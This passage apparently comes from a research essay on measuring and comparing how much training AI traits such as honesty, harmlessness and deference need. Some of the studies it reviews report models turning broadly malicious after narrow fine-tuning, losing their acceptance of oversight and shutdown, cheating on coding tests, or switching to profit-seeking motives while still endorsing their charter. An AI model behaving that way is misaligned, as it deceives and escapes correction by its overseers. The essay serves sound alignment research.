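In reinforcement learning, progress can also be slow when a behaviour is rare, because the language model has to produce it before it can be rewarded. In an equally simple model of this process, the gain from each attempt is proportional to p(1 − p). Harmlessness then looks 2.1 times easier, but the change matters more for rare traits. A trait starting at 0.1% would need about 50 times the dose of one starting at 20%, compared with only 2.5 times if every example added equally to the log-odds. Neither calculation is a forecast, because real language models have billions of parameters and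 practical methods rescale rewards. But they show that how much to correct for the starting rate depends on the training method.

The team can check the assumption against the tests it ran during training. After half the harmlessness dose, the model should refuse 60% of harmful requests if the log-odds of refusal rise steadily, or 79% if gains shrink as the failure rate falls. Both predictions may be wrong, particularly if the model learns to refuse one kind of request long before another.

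An average rate can also understate how much training has to change. If the initial 20% came from a model that always refused the most blatant fifth of requests and refused the rest 1% of the time, the rate on the rest would have to rise from 1% to 87.5% to bring the average to 90%. That is a change of 6.5 in log-odds, nearly twice the 3.58 calculated from the average.

A simpler method needs no formula. On its way to 90%, the model passed through 60% on harmlessness, where honesty started. The team can count the clean-equivalent examples that harmlessness needed to get from 60% to 90% and compare that number with honesty's 500. If harmlessness needed 200, it was 2.5 times easier to train over the same range, whatever the shape of the curves. But a model trained up to 60% may have fewer easy prompts left to learn than one that started there. The method also doesn't work when one trait starts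 above the other's criterion.

### Changing the starting point

Starting rates depend on the model's earlier training, including training by other people. Nguyen gave models a user's message in which a coin toss decides whether the user will ask for a harmless task or a harmful one, and cut the message off just before the result. Base models from three families, with up to 72 billion parameters, assigned the two outcomes roughly equal probability. Most of the chat models built from them assigned a higher probability to the harmless task, about 83% in one Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

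Nguyen also followed two versions of a model called OLMo through post-training, the training that comes after pretraining. The bias appeared in one version during preference training on chat responses, but never in the other, whose preference data compared the quality of reasoning. The bias is in the model's predictions of a user's words, so it isn't a refusal rate, but the result suggests that a leaning towards harmlessness can come mostly from post-training. If the team in the running example had started from a finished chat model, its earlier post-training would already have supplied part of the harmlessness dose.

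Tice and colleagues pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
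|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A difference in starting rates can therefore come from a small part of the pretraining text, and it can persist through post-training. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model whose pretraining included text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The tests were simple choices between two actions, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per model.

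One result from Tice and colleagues complicates any correction based on starting rates. The model pretrained on text about misaligned AI started slightly worse than the ordinary model but was better after the same post-training. They think early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, a model can start further from a trait and still learn it faster.

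OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a related result in a larger model. The researchers used part of the same collection of documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the model trained on documents about aligned AI did best and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI did worst. On most chat tests, the two were about equally aligned, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. The researchers hypothesise that both kinds of document made the subject more salient, so that the models learned good behaviour from fewer examples. On tests where the model acted by itself, they found no significant difference on average.

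In experiments by Baines and colleagues, a few contrary examples greatly weakened a strong starting tendency. They midtrained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who followed the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. Both models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. In a separate run, they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model then followed the charter 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time.

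The same 164 examples therefore moved the charter model by 4.1 units of log-odds and the profit model by 2.6. Pretraining may explain part of the difference. A smaller model that had not been trained on documents about either motive followed the charter in only 22% of conflicts, so profit was probably closer to the default. The size of the gap is uncertain because most conditions had only one training run. The charter model also endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a team that measured closeness by asking a model about its values would have missed the change.

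Two models with equal starting rates can still respond differently to the same training. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained tiny two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. Some networks were trained on an even mix of both tasks throughout, while others started with mostly one task and had an even mix by the end. Bruijns and colleagues kept only networks with at least 90% accuracy on both tasks, then trained them to refuse one. The networks trained on an even mix throughout also began refusing the other task, whereas the others mostly didn't. The constant even mix had led networks to use the same internal components for both tasks, which an accuracy test couldn't reveal.

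Associations learned earlier can also change what fine-tuning teaches much larger models. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, midtrained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents saying that AI systems behave unsafely only in a special context marked by a newly coined token. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice with that token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model gave misaligned answers on 17% of broader tests, compared with 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but hadn't been trained on the documents. The method didn't work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

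Some traits may depend more on pretraining than others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much a model saw of the misaligned version of two artificial tasks during pretraining, then fine-tuned the model on that version in a single domain. For the easy task, the share seen in pretraining had little effect on how far the misaligned behaviour spread to other domains. For the hard task, the ratio of the effect in other domains to the effect in the fine-tuning domain rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share increased. If this holds for real traits, using the same formula to correct for pretraining will tend to undercorrect for traits that are complicated to carry out.

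### A nuisance to remove or part of what ease means

Some researchers treat a trait's closeness to what the pretrained model already does as a confound. If honesty needs little training because the web is full of honest answers, they argue, the result reflects the web more than honesty itself. Baines and colleagues chose an invented world partly to keep earlier associations from affecting the results. They admit that they couldn't remove these associations completely, and that studying how training interacts with existing tendencies is in some ways more realistic.

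The opposing view is that a trait is easy to train mostly because of the model's prior. Italian is easier than Chinese for a Spanish speaker largely because it resembles Spanish, and a comparison that corrected for the resemblance would leave out much of what makes Italian easier. Li and colleagues similarly explain emergent misalignment as predictable from the training data and the model's existing representations. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that becoming generally malicious is a more stable and efficient solution for a model than giving bad answers only on the subject it was trained on. An ordinary chat model almost never gives malicious answers, so its starting rate would make general malice look hard to instil. The trait is easy to instil because of how the model tends to generalise, and a researcher who corrected for that tendency would lose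 the finding.

 The two sides are asking different questions, and each question needs its own figure from the running example.

A developer planning how much to train this model can use the doses of 405 and 500 without adjustment, because the plan only has to cover the training the model still needs. The developer would need new figures for a model with different pretraining.

A researcher who wants to know which trait responds more to each example should adjust for the traits' starting rates, either by using log-odds or by comparing the two traits over the same range. Harmlessness then looks about 2.5 times easier to instil, or 1.6 times if gains shrink as the failure rate falls. The adjustment removes the difference in how far each trait has to move, but not the other effects of pretraining, such as shared internal components or a subject that earlier documents made salient.

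The claim that honesty is easier to instil in language models in general needs experiments like those of Tice and colleagues, because no formula can show how a differently pretrained model would have behaved. In such experiments, researchers change the pretraining text, give every model the same training in the traits and check whether the traits still rank in the same order. If the claim is that human writing makes some aims more natural for a model than others, the starting rates are evidence for it, and the team should report them without correcting for them.

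## Measuring the curves and reading them against each other

The model reached 90% at a dose of 405 for harmlessness and 500 for honesty, but each dose is only one point on a learning curve. At a lower criterion, the ratio between the doses could have been quite different, and the ranking could even have reversed. To find out, the team has to measure both curves in full.

### Matching the tests

The team should test on trigger prompts that the model hasn't trained on. If the training set contains rewordings of a test prompt, the model has in effect seen it, so the team should hold out whole situations. Rewordings of one situation also add less information than the same number of separate situations would. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether models accept being stopped or modified, using 30 situations phrased six ways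 each. Models tend to answer different phrasings of one question alike, and this made the variance of some comparisons up to three times as large.

The two tests should also be equally hard. If the honesty test contains mostly blatant falsehoods and the harmlessness test contains well-disguised requests, honesty will reach 90% sooner for that reason alone. The choice of prompts can also affect which kind of training looks best. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models trained to censor political topics. They generated 960 questions and kept the 100 on which one model was least accurate, preferring questions that it sometimes answered truthfully. They expected that a method for removing refusals would easily have beaten the others if they had chosen questions the model always refused.

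To match difficulty, the team can have several outside models answer a large pool of prompts for each trait, then pick prompts so that both tests have the same spread of pass rates. But if most models find honesty easier, this procedure will pick unusually hard honesty prompts and hide part of the difference, so the team should also report results on a random sample of trigger prompts. It shouldn't pick prompts by the failures of the model it is about to train, because some of those failures happened by chance and the model will score better on a retest even without training.

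Grader errors can make a given score harder to reach for one trait than for another. Suppose the honesty grader rejects 5% of honest replies and accepts 10% of dishonest ones. A model that is honest 90% of the time will score 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 10%, or 86.5%, and it has to be honest about 94% of the time to score 90%. If the team has measured both error rates for each trait, it can correct for them with the formula it used for classifier errors in trigger frequency. The two rates can be very different. Kaplan checked a grader on 200 medical questions and found that the grader accepted every correct answer but caught only 77% of the harmful ones.

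Even so, a larger test usually improves precision more than a better grader does. In Kaplan's experiments, the grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. The tests also differed in sensitivity. In the test of whether a model declines extra power for itself, the smallest change Kaplan could reliably detect was about 3 percentage points when the model scored near 95%, and 6.5 to 11 points when it scored lower. The test of refusing harmful requests had only 35 questions, and its smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points. A team that defined the dose as the amount of training needed to produce the first significant change would thus find that traits with larger tests seemed to need less training.

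### Doses, repeated runs and the criterion

The doses should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because early examples usually change a model much more than later ones. Nine doses that double from 25 to 6,400 examples cover the range. Nine equally spaced doses between the same limits would be about 800 examples apart, so the team would have no measurements between 25 and about 800.

The team can train a separate model for each dose, as Kaplan did, or save copies of one model during a single long run. Saving copies takes less compute but can give misleading results if the recipe lowers the learning rate towards the end, because a copy from the middle hasn't had the small final adjustments that a shorter complete run would include. Dhoot and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on risk aversion by keeping the learning rate constant. Either way, the team should repeat the training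 with several random seeds, which vary things like the order of the examples.

One run by Dhoot and colleagues shows why training runs need repeats. They scored models by how often they chose the moderately cautious option in a set of gambles. A Gemma model with 31 billion parameters scored 79% after 10 million tokens of training, 52% after 20 million and 67% at the end. Under a 75% criterion, it would have passed at the first of these points and failed at the other two. Dhoot and colleagues trained each model only once on each constitution, so we can't tell whether a second run would have dipped too.

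A team that reports the dose at which the model first passes will also tend to report too low a dose. On 200 prompts, a model with a true rate of 87% has about one chance in eight of scoring 90% or more, and every further test gives it another chance. It is better to fit a smooth curve to all the results and read the dose from that. If the results are too jagged for a smooth curve, the team can require the model to meet the criterion at the next dose too.

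The team should fix these rules and the criterion before training. The criterion has to be above both starting rates and far enough below the ceiling for differences to show. When one of Kaplan's models reasoned before answering, 97% of its replies got the top mark on a seven-point scale, so there was almost no room to measure improvement.

### Two control arms

A rising curve shows that the model changed during training, but the trait's examples may not have caused the change. Two control arms help to separate the causes. In one, the team removes the trait's examples and trains on the rest of the mix. If nothing remains, this arm is the untrained model. In the other, the team replaces the trait's examples with the same number of generic ones, so the model gets the same amount of training. Any difference between the trait's curve and the generic arm is then due to what the trait's examples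 teach.

Casademunt and colleagues included a generic arm when they tried to make the censored models more honest. Their honesty data contained truthful answers given despite instructions to deceive, and confessions to earlier deception, none of it about the censored topics. They trained on up to 5,000 examples and compared the results with training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers. Alpaca also led to high honesty scores, although the honesty data led to higher ones. Without the generic arm, they would have attributed the whole gain to the honesty data, when part of it came from fine-tuning on almost anything.

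The benefit disappeared when DeepSeek, another Chinese model, rewrote the generic Alpaca answers. Honesty fell according to the main text, but stayed close to the baseline according to the appendix. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original answers may have taught the models non-Chinese values, or that ordinary fine-tuning may undo censorship training. They compared the data sets on only ten questions, and their score rewards complete answers as well as truthful ones, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a team should have the same model write the generic answers and the trait's answers.

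Generic training can also push traits in different directions. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. The 0% version serves as a generic arm because it contains only correct advice. Its refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than the untrained model's for Llama, and 31 points lower for Qwen when Qwen answered without reasoning first. After the same training, Qwen was at least as likely to decline extra power as before. These comparisons weren't planned in advance, but they agree with earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. If Kaplan had compared the harmful versions only with the untrained models, the whole drop in refusals would have been attributed to the harmful answers, including the part that any fine-tuning would have caused.

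The generic arm should cover several doses, because its effect can come early and then fade. As a control, Dhoot and colleagues trained models on the persona of someone who looks after a small-town mineral museum. After 1 million tokens, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma control chose the cautious option 27% of the time, more often than any of the twelve versions trained to be risk-averse. By the end of training, it had fallen to 22%, while the risk-averse versions had reached 65% to 86%. A team that stopped at 1 million tokens without the control would have mistaken a generic effect of training for early progress in risk aversion.

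In the running example, suppose 2,000 generic examples raise honesty from 60% to 72%, while 2,000 honesty examples raise it from 60% to 90%. Then 12 of the 30 points would have come without any honesty examples. If generic examples leave harmlessness at 20%, all of its 70-point gain came from harmlessness examples. The doses to criterion stay the same, but the comparison now favours harmlessness more strongly.

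### When a single ratio exists

Pharmacologists have long had to compare dose curves. Suppose preparation B is preparation A diluted to half strength. It then takes twice as much of B to produce any given effect, and on a graph with log dose on the horizontal axis, B's curve is A's curve moved to the right. The statistician D. J. Finney, whose *Statistical Method in Biological Assay* appeared in 1952, explained why a drug's relative potency is a single number only when the curves differ by a horizontal shift like this.

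The same reasoning applies to traits. Let F_A(d) and F_B(d) be the levels of traits A and B after a dose d. The curves are parallel on log dose if there is one number ρ such that, for every dose,

F_B(d) = F_A(d/ρ)

If the curves for traits A and B are parallel on a log-dose scale, with B's shifted by log ρ, then B needs ρ times A's dose to reach any criterion. Conversely, if the ratio of doses is ρ at every criterion, the horizontal distance between the curves is always log ρ, so they are parallel.

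Now suppose trait A reaches 50% after 200 examples and 90% after 800, while trait B reaches 50% after 400 and 90% after 6,400. A is 2 times easier to train at the first criterion and 8 times easier at the second. To fill in the rest of the curves, assume that the odds of showing A triple each time the dose doubles, and that the odds of showing B triple each time the dose quadruples:

| Criterion | Dose for A | Dose for B | Comparison |
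|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 25 | B is 2 times easier |
| 25% | 100 | 100 | Equal |
| 50% | 200 | 400 | A is 2 times easier |
| 75% | 400 | 1,600 | A is 4 times easier |
| 90% | 800 | 6,400 | A is 8 times easier |

The curves cross at 100 examples, so two researchers applying different criteria to the same data could correctly report, in one case, that B is easier to train and, in the other, that A is much easier. Both should state their criterion with any ratio they give.

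Traits with different starting rates can't have parallel curves over the whole range. At very small doses, harmlessness stays near 20% and honesty near 60%, so shifting one curve sideways can't line it up with the other there. The team has to compare the curves over a range they share, or first convert them to one of the gain scores that adjust for the starting rate.

Over that range, the team can fit a separate slope to each curve and estimate the ratio of the slopes. A ratio of 1 means the curves are parallel. If the difference from 1 isn't statistically significant, the team may have had too few runs to detect it. The team should therefore decide in advance how large a departure from 1 it would tolerate, then check whether the confidence interval around the ratio stays within that limit.

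### Curves that don't fit one ratio

Published curves often have different slopes. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four sets of human preferences. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy most for SafeRLHF, a safety data set, by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points depending on the model. The paper cites an earlier estimate of 1.1 points per doubling for preferences about summaries. At those rates, gaining five points would take about 2 to 4 times as much safety data but about 23 times as much summary data.

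A curve depends on the data set as well as the trait. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bai and colleagues released. More data sometimes lowered scores on a broader benchmark. A team that used a good data set for one trait and a poor one for another could easily mistake the difference in data quality for a difference between the traits.

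Other curves stay nearly flat and then rise steeply. Dhoot and colleagues report that Gemma models needed more than about 2 million tokens before character training made them noticeably more risk-averse. The table shows how often three models chose the cautious option when they trained on the same constitution:

| Training tokens | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 46% | 11% | 14% |
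| 1 million | 59% | 22% | 17% |
| 2 million | 59% | 33% | 21% |
| 4 million | 58% | 38% | 31% |
| 8 million | 57% | 67% | 74% |
| 20 million | 54% | 86% | 85% |

At 4 million tokens, Qwen looks like the easiest model to make risk-averse, partly because it started much higher. By 8 million, both Gemma models have overtaken it, and Qwen has begun to slip back.

The 2-million threshold is only a rough description, even for Gemma. With a constitution that used statements of identity and left out sample values of the utility curve, the 12-billion-parameter model was at 20% after 4 million tokens and 83% after 8 million. With one that used procedures and included those values, it was at 44% after 2 million and 63% after 8 million. The model reached 40% sooner with the procedures, but it reached 80% only with the statements of identity. If two descriptions of one trait can produce crossing curves,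 a crossing between two traits may come from their wording. Each of these curves comes from a single run, though, so part of the irregularity could be chance.

Sometimes a threshold depends on how researchers test the model. Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned Qwen models with and without reasoning before the answer. The table gives the change in each trait, in percentage points, relative to the model trained only on correct medical advice:

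| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining extra power, with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Declining extra power, without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Accepting oversight, without reasoning | −1.7 | −2.8 | −10.1 | −19.7 | −17.2 |

When the models reason before answering, they seem to resist harmful training until nearly all the training answers are harmful, but without reasoning they get steadily worse as the harmful share rises. About 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change when 75% of the answers were harmful. A team that tested honesty with reasoning and harmlessness without it could therefore find a threshold for honesty and none for harmlessness, even if training had affected both traits in the same way.

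Kaplan's experiment measures how easily training removes good traits, which may differ from how easily it instils them. The bottom two rows do compare two traits under equal conditions. Interpolating between the measured points, I estimate that scores fell by 10 points at a harmful share of about 38% for declining extra power and 75% for accepting oversight. On this measure, accepting oversight, which is one part of deference, was harder to remove. But the oversight test could reliably detect only changes of at least 8 or 9 points, so the twofold difference is imprecise.

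Stronger training data don't always have a stronger effect, either. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and had the data rated for how explicitly harmful they were. Broad misalignment did not rise steadily with explicitness. When they updated all of the model's parameters, models trained on some data sets gave misaligned answers to about 22% of unrelated questions, while models trained on others gave almost none. They attribute the pattern to how far the training task is from the model's existing representation of a malicious character, and to how much the training method can change the model.

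The training method mattered for insecure code in particular. A model that could learn only through a small set of added weights gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a model whose parameters could all change. Explicitness is a different variable from the number of examples, and the four data sets also differ in subject. But the result is a reason not to assume that stronger-looking training data will produce a stronger response.

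### Changes that behaviour doesn't show yet

A curve may look flat even while the model is learning. For instance, if training raises the probability of an honest reply from 0.1% to 1%, the team could easily miss the change in 200 samples.

To catch such changes, the team can reuse the pairs of replies it wrote to measure closeness before training. At each dose, it calculates a margin from the log-probabilities of each pair:

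Margin = log P(reply with the trait) − log P(reply without it)

If the model always gives the more probable of the two replies, its behaviour changes only when the margin becomes positive. Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution across prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of −4 before training, and each doubling of the dose raises the average by 1. With successive doublings, the share of prompts on which the model shows the trait rises from almost zero to 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. The average margin rises steadily, but anyone who looked only at behaviour would see a threshold. Dhoot's published curves record only choices, so we can't tell from them whether Gemma's sudden rise came from a steady rise in the margin.

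Accuracy can also hide changes in the other direction. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in one preference data set, reward models kept 93% to 95% of their original accuracy. But the probability they assigned to the better response moved towards 50%, so they were much closer to changing their answers than their accuracy suggested.

Log-probabilities may also help predict which training data will change behaviour. The fine-tuning loss is the average negative log-probability of the training replies. Drake and Eberstadt measured how much the malicious character's direction in the model's activations mattered for this loss. Their four data sets had the same order by this measure as by the broad misalignment they caused. With only four data sets, a random ordering would match one time in 24.

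Readings of a model's activations can also move before its behaviour does. Kaplan expressed these readings as a share of the total shift caused by entirely harmful training. When a quarter of the training answers were harmful, the reading for harmlessness had moved 54% of the way, while those for honesty, deference and power-seeking had moved 18% to 20%. The curves for different traits may therefore differ in shape, but the total shift for harmlessness was the smallest, so its percentages are the least reliable.

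An early signal isn't evidence that the model has learned the trait in any useful sense. At the 75% dose, the power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way, but the model's answers after reasoning had barely changed. Correct medical advice alone had moved the same reading about twice as far as harmful advice moved it beyond that point. Internal measures and log-probabilities therefore need the generic control arm as much as behaviour does. The team should plot them separately and base the dose to criterion on behaviour.

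### What to publish

The team should publish every run's score at every dose, including the control arms, and the number of independent situations in each test, so that readers can apply their own criterion. Shen and colleagues similarly ask anyone who releases a preference data set to report how much the full set adds over the first 10% to 25% of it.

The team should also give doses to several criteria, with an interval for each ratio. Since doses vary by proportions, it is best to average their logarithms:

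Interval for the ratio = exp(difference in mean log dose ± t × standard error)

Here t is the usual small-sample multiplier, 2.78 for three runs per trait if the runs vary about equally. Suppose three runs on trait A reach 50% after 160, 200 and 250 examples, and three on trait B after 320, 400 and 500. B then needs 2 times as many examples as A, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.3. Suppose the same runs reach 90% after 640, 800 and 1,000 examples for A, and 4,800, 6,400 and 8,500 for B. B then needs about 8 times as many, with an interval from 4.5 to 14. The intervals don't overlap, so an average of the two ratios would misrepresent both.

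These intervals cover only the variation between training runs. The choice of test situations adds further variation, which the team can estimate as Kaplan did, by repeatedly resampling the situations it used and recalculating the result. Each resample should keep all of a situation's phrasings together, or the interval will be too narrow.

Some models will never reach a criterion, and leaving them out would make the trait look easier to instil than it is. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, never chose the cautious option more than 59% of the time under any of the twelve risk-averse constitutions. For a criterion of 60%, the correct entry is "not reached within 20 million tokens", and any ratio calculated from it is a lower bound.

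## A worked comparison of seven traits trained together

In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on fifteen desirable traits at once and published separate scores for seven of them. They wanted to know whether good behaviour spreads beyond the situations in the training data, and they made no claim about which trait is easiest to train. But a reader could easily take the seven gains as evidence on that question, especially as one of the traits is deference.

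### The experiment

To make the training data, Jagadeesh and colleagues gave a language model one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering, and a description of one trait. The model wrote a realistic conversation in which good behaviour required more than general helpfulness or a flat refusal. Each conversation had its own rubric listing what a good response should do and which failures it should avoid.

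In one truthfulness example, a blogger asks whether a turmeric trial for Crohn's disease that the assistant cited earlier is real. Under the rubric, a good reply clearly retracts the citation, invents no others, and makes only claims the blogger can check. In a downside-aware planning example, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, but the change would need new firmware while most of the robots are working. The rubric favours the least risky workable plan, such as updating a few charging robots, with a way to undo the change.

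These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mix. A baseline model was trained on the standard mix alone, from the same starting point and with the same amount of compute. Both models then responded to held-out conversations for seven of the fifteen traits.

| Trait | What the model should do | Baseline | With trait training |
|---|---|---|---|
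| Truthfulness | Keep to the strongest claim the evidence supports | 0.371 | 0.542 |
| Metacognitive transparency | Make assumptions, uncertainty and self-corrections visible | 0.323 | 0.467 |
| Deference | Accept correction and shutdown, and preserve oversight | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| Downside-aware planning | Spot serious hazards early and prefer reversible steps | 0.372 | 0.576 |
| Power-asymmetry awareness | Protect the weaker party's agency and safety | 0.499 | 0.724 |
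| Anti-hierarchy governance | Favour open criteria over prestige and dominance | 0.515 | 0.752 |
| Universalizable fairness | Apply standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places | 0.532 | 0.764 |

The overall score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The unweighted averages of the seven trait scores are slightly higher, at 0.411 and 0.613, so the traits probably had unequal numbers of test conversations.

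### Four rankings from the same scores

Jagadeesh and colleagues did not rank the traits. Applying the four gain scores from the running example to their published averages, with the baseline as the starting value, gives these results:

| Trait | Points gained | Increase as a ratio | Headroom closed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-hierarchy governance | 23.7 (1st) | 46.0% (4th) | 48.9% (2nd) | 1.05 (1st) |
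| Universalizable fairness | 23.2 (2nd) | 43.6% (7th) | 49.6% (1st) | 1.05 (2nd) |
| Power-asymmetry awareness | 22.5 (3rd) | 45.1% (5th) | 44.9% (3rd) | 0.97 (3rd) |
| Deference | 20.4 (joint 4th) | 77.3% (1st) | 27.7% (5th) | 0.90 (4th) |
| Downside-aware planning | 20.4 (joint 4th) | 54.8% (2nd) | 32.5% (4th) | 0.83 (5th) |
| Truthfulness | 17.1 (6th) | 46.1% (3rd) | 27.2% (6th) | 0.70 (6th) |
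| Metacognitive transparency | 14.4 (7th) | 44.6% (6th) | 21.3% (7th) | 0.61 (7th) |

How easy deference looks to train depends on the measure. It has by far the largest ratio of any trait, mainly because it had the lowest baseline. Downside-aware planning gained exactly as many points from a higher baseline, so its ratio is smaller. Deference looks harder to train when measured by headroom, because training closed only 28% of its headroom, compared with about half for fairness.

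Deference is ahead of truthfulness on all four scores, but only by half a percentage point on headroom. It improved more than fairness by ratio but less on the other three scores. The clearest result is for metacognitive transparency, which is last on three scores and sixth on the ratio. The ratio's order is mostly meaningless below second place, because the other five traits all improved by 44% to 46%.

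Rubric averages aren't proportions, which makes their log-odds hard to interpret. An average of 0.468 could come from a model that satisfies about half of the rubric every time, or from one that does very well in half the conversations and badly in the rest. Here the log-odds only give more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. It would be better to convert each response's score before averaging, as Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) did in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, but that can't be done from published averages.

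Small differences between the gains may also be due to chance. The gains in deference and truthfulness, for example, differ by 3.3 points. If each test had 500 conversations, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, and the four averages were independent, the 95% margin of error for that difference would be about 5 points. Comparing the two models on the same conversations would reduce this margin, but variation between training runs would add to it. The error bars on the published curves cover only variation between test samples.

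### Confounds the design handles

Every test conversation was written to call for its trait, so a trait like deference, which rarely matters in ordinary chat, isn't at a disadvantage for that reason. But the tests barely measure whether the model holds back when a trait doesn't apply. A model that gave in to every correction, including mistaken ones, could do well on deference unless the rubrics penalised this.

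The specifications also have the same form. Each published definition is a single sentence beginning "whether the model", and the same process turned all of them into conversations and rubrics. But the definitions differ in breadth. Truthfulness is about keeping to supportable claims, while deference includes both accepting shutdown and avoiding manipulation. A conversation about shutdown may teach the model little about manipulation, and vice versa.

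All seven traits also shared one training run, so the model, optimiser settings and total compute were the same for each. A difference between deference and truthfulness therefore can't be due to a better learning rate or more training steps for one of them.

As a further control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This model was not significantly better than the baseline on any of ten evaluations from outside the trait data, whereas the model trained with trait rewards improved significantly on seven of them. This is good evidence that the trait rewards, and not just the conversations, caused the wider gains. However, the paper does not report the control's scores on the seven traits, so readers can't subtract the effect of generic training from each trait's gain.

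### What the scores leave open

Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report how many conversations each trait had, which is the main obstacle to comparing how easily the traits were trained. If the shares were equal, each of the fifteen traits would have made up a third of one percent of the training mix. But if deference had 29% more conversations than truthfulness, and each conversation raised the log-odds by the same amount, the extra conversations alone would explain why deference gained 0.90 and truthfulness 0.70.

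They also don't report the grader's error rate for each trait. Hunter's group had a second model re-score 50 responses for each of 24 traits. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.92 overall but ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 for individual traits, so a grader can be reliable on average but much less reliable for one trait. If the truthfulness grader rejected 10% of good answers and accepted 10% of bad ones, the observed gain of 17.1 points would mean a true gain of 21.4. Truthfulness would then have gained more than deference, provided the deference grader made no mistakes.

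The highest achievable score may also vary by trait. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that deference and metacognitive transparency remain relative weaknesses in recent models from several companies. The models may be worse at these traits, or the rubrics may be stricter. If the best possible deference score were 0.8, training would have closed 38% of the headroom instead of 28%, and deference would rank above downside-aware planning.

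The baseline model is a fair comparison for the trait data, but its scores aren't the starting rates. It had already been through a full run of standard reinforcement learning, which could have raised some traits and lowered others. Suppose the original model scored 0.35 on deference and standard training reduced this to 0.264. The trait data would still have made a difference of 20.4 points, but the score would have risen by only 11.8 points from the original 0.35. Calculating headroom closed or log-odds therefore requires the score from before either run.

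The comparison also used only one dose level, 5% of the mix. Jagadeesh and colleagues plot each trait's score against progress through training, which is more useful than a final score alone. But the doses of all fifteen traits increase together as training proceeds, so the curves can't show what would happen if a developer doubled one trait's share.

No single score would work as the criterion for having learned each of the seven traits. The baseline model scored 0.532 on fairness, while the trained model reached only 0.467 on metacognitive transparency, so a criterion low enough for transparency would count fairness as learned without any trait data. The four traits with the lowest baselines could be compared over the range from 0.372 to 0.467, since all four scores crossed it if they started near their baselines. OpenAI could do this with the saved results, without training another model,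 but would also need each trait's dose.

### How training on one trait changes another

Even if the doses were known, a trait's gain might not come from the conversations meant to train it. The best evidence for such spillover in OpenAI's experiment is a run in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations, with rewards for beneficial behaviour. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The average improvement was 11.3 percentage points. On a test with impossible coding tasks, where higher scores mean less cheating, it scored 0.400 and the baseline 0.136.

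Medical conversations teach nothing about cheating on code, so something broader than the subject must have carried over. The run doesn't show which trait was responsible, because it restricted the subject of the conversations but not the traits. Honest answers about medicine may have made the model more honest about code, or several traits may have contributed.

Reinforcement learning can change a trait that nobody rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes under selection. If a response keeps the same trait score before and after an update, the equation is

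Change in trait level = Cov(ω, s)

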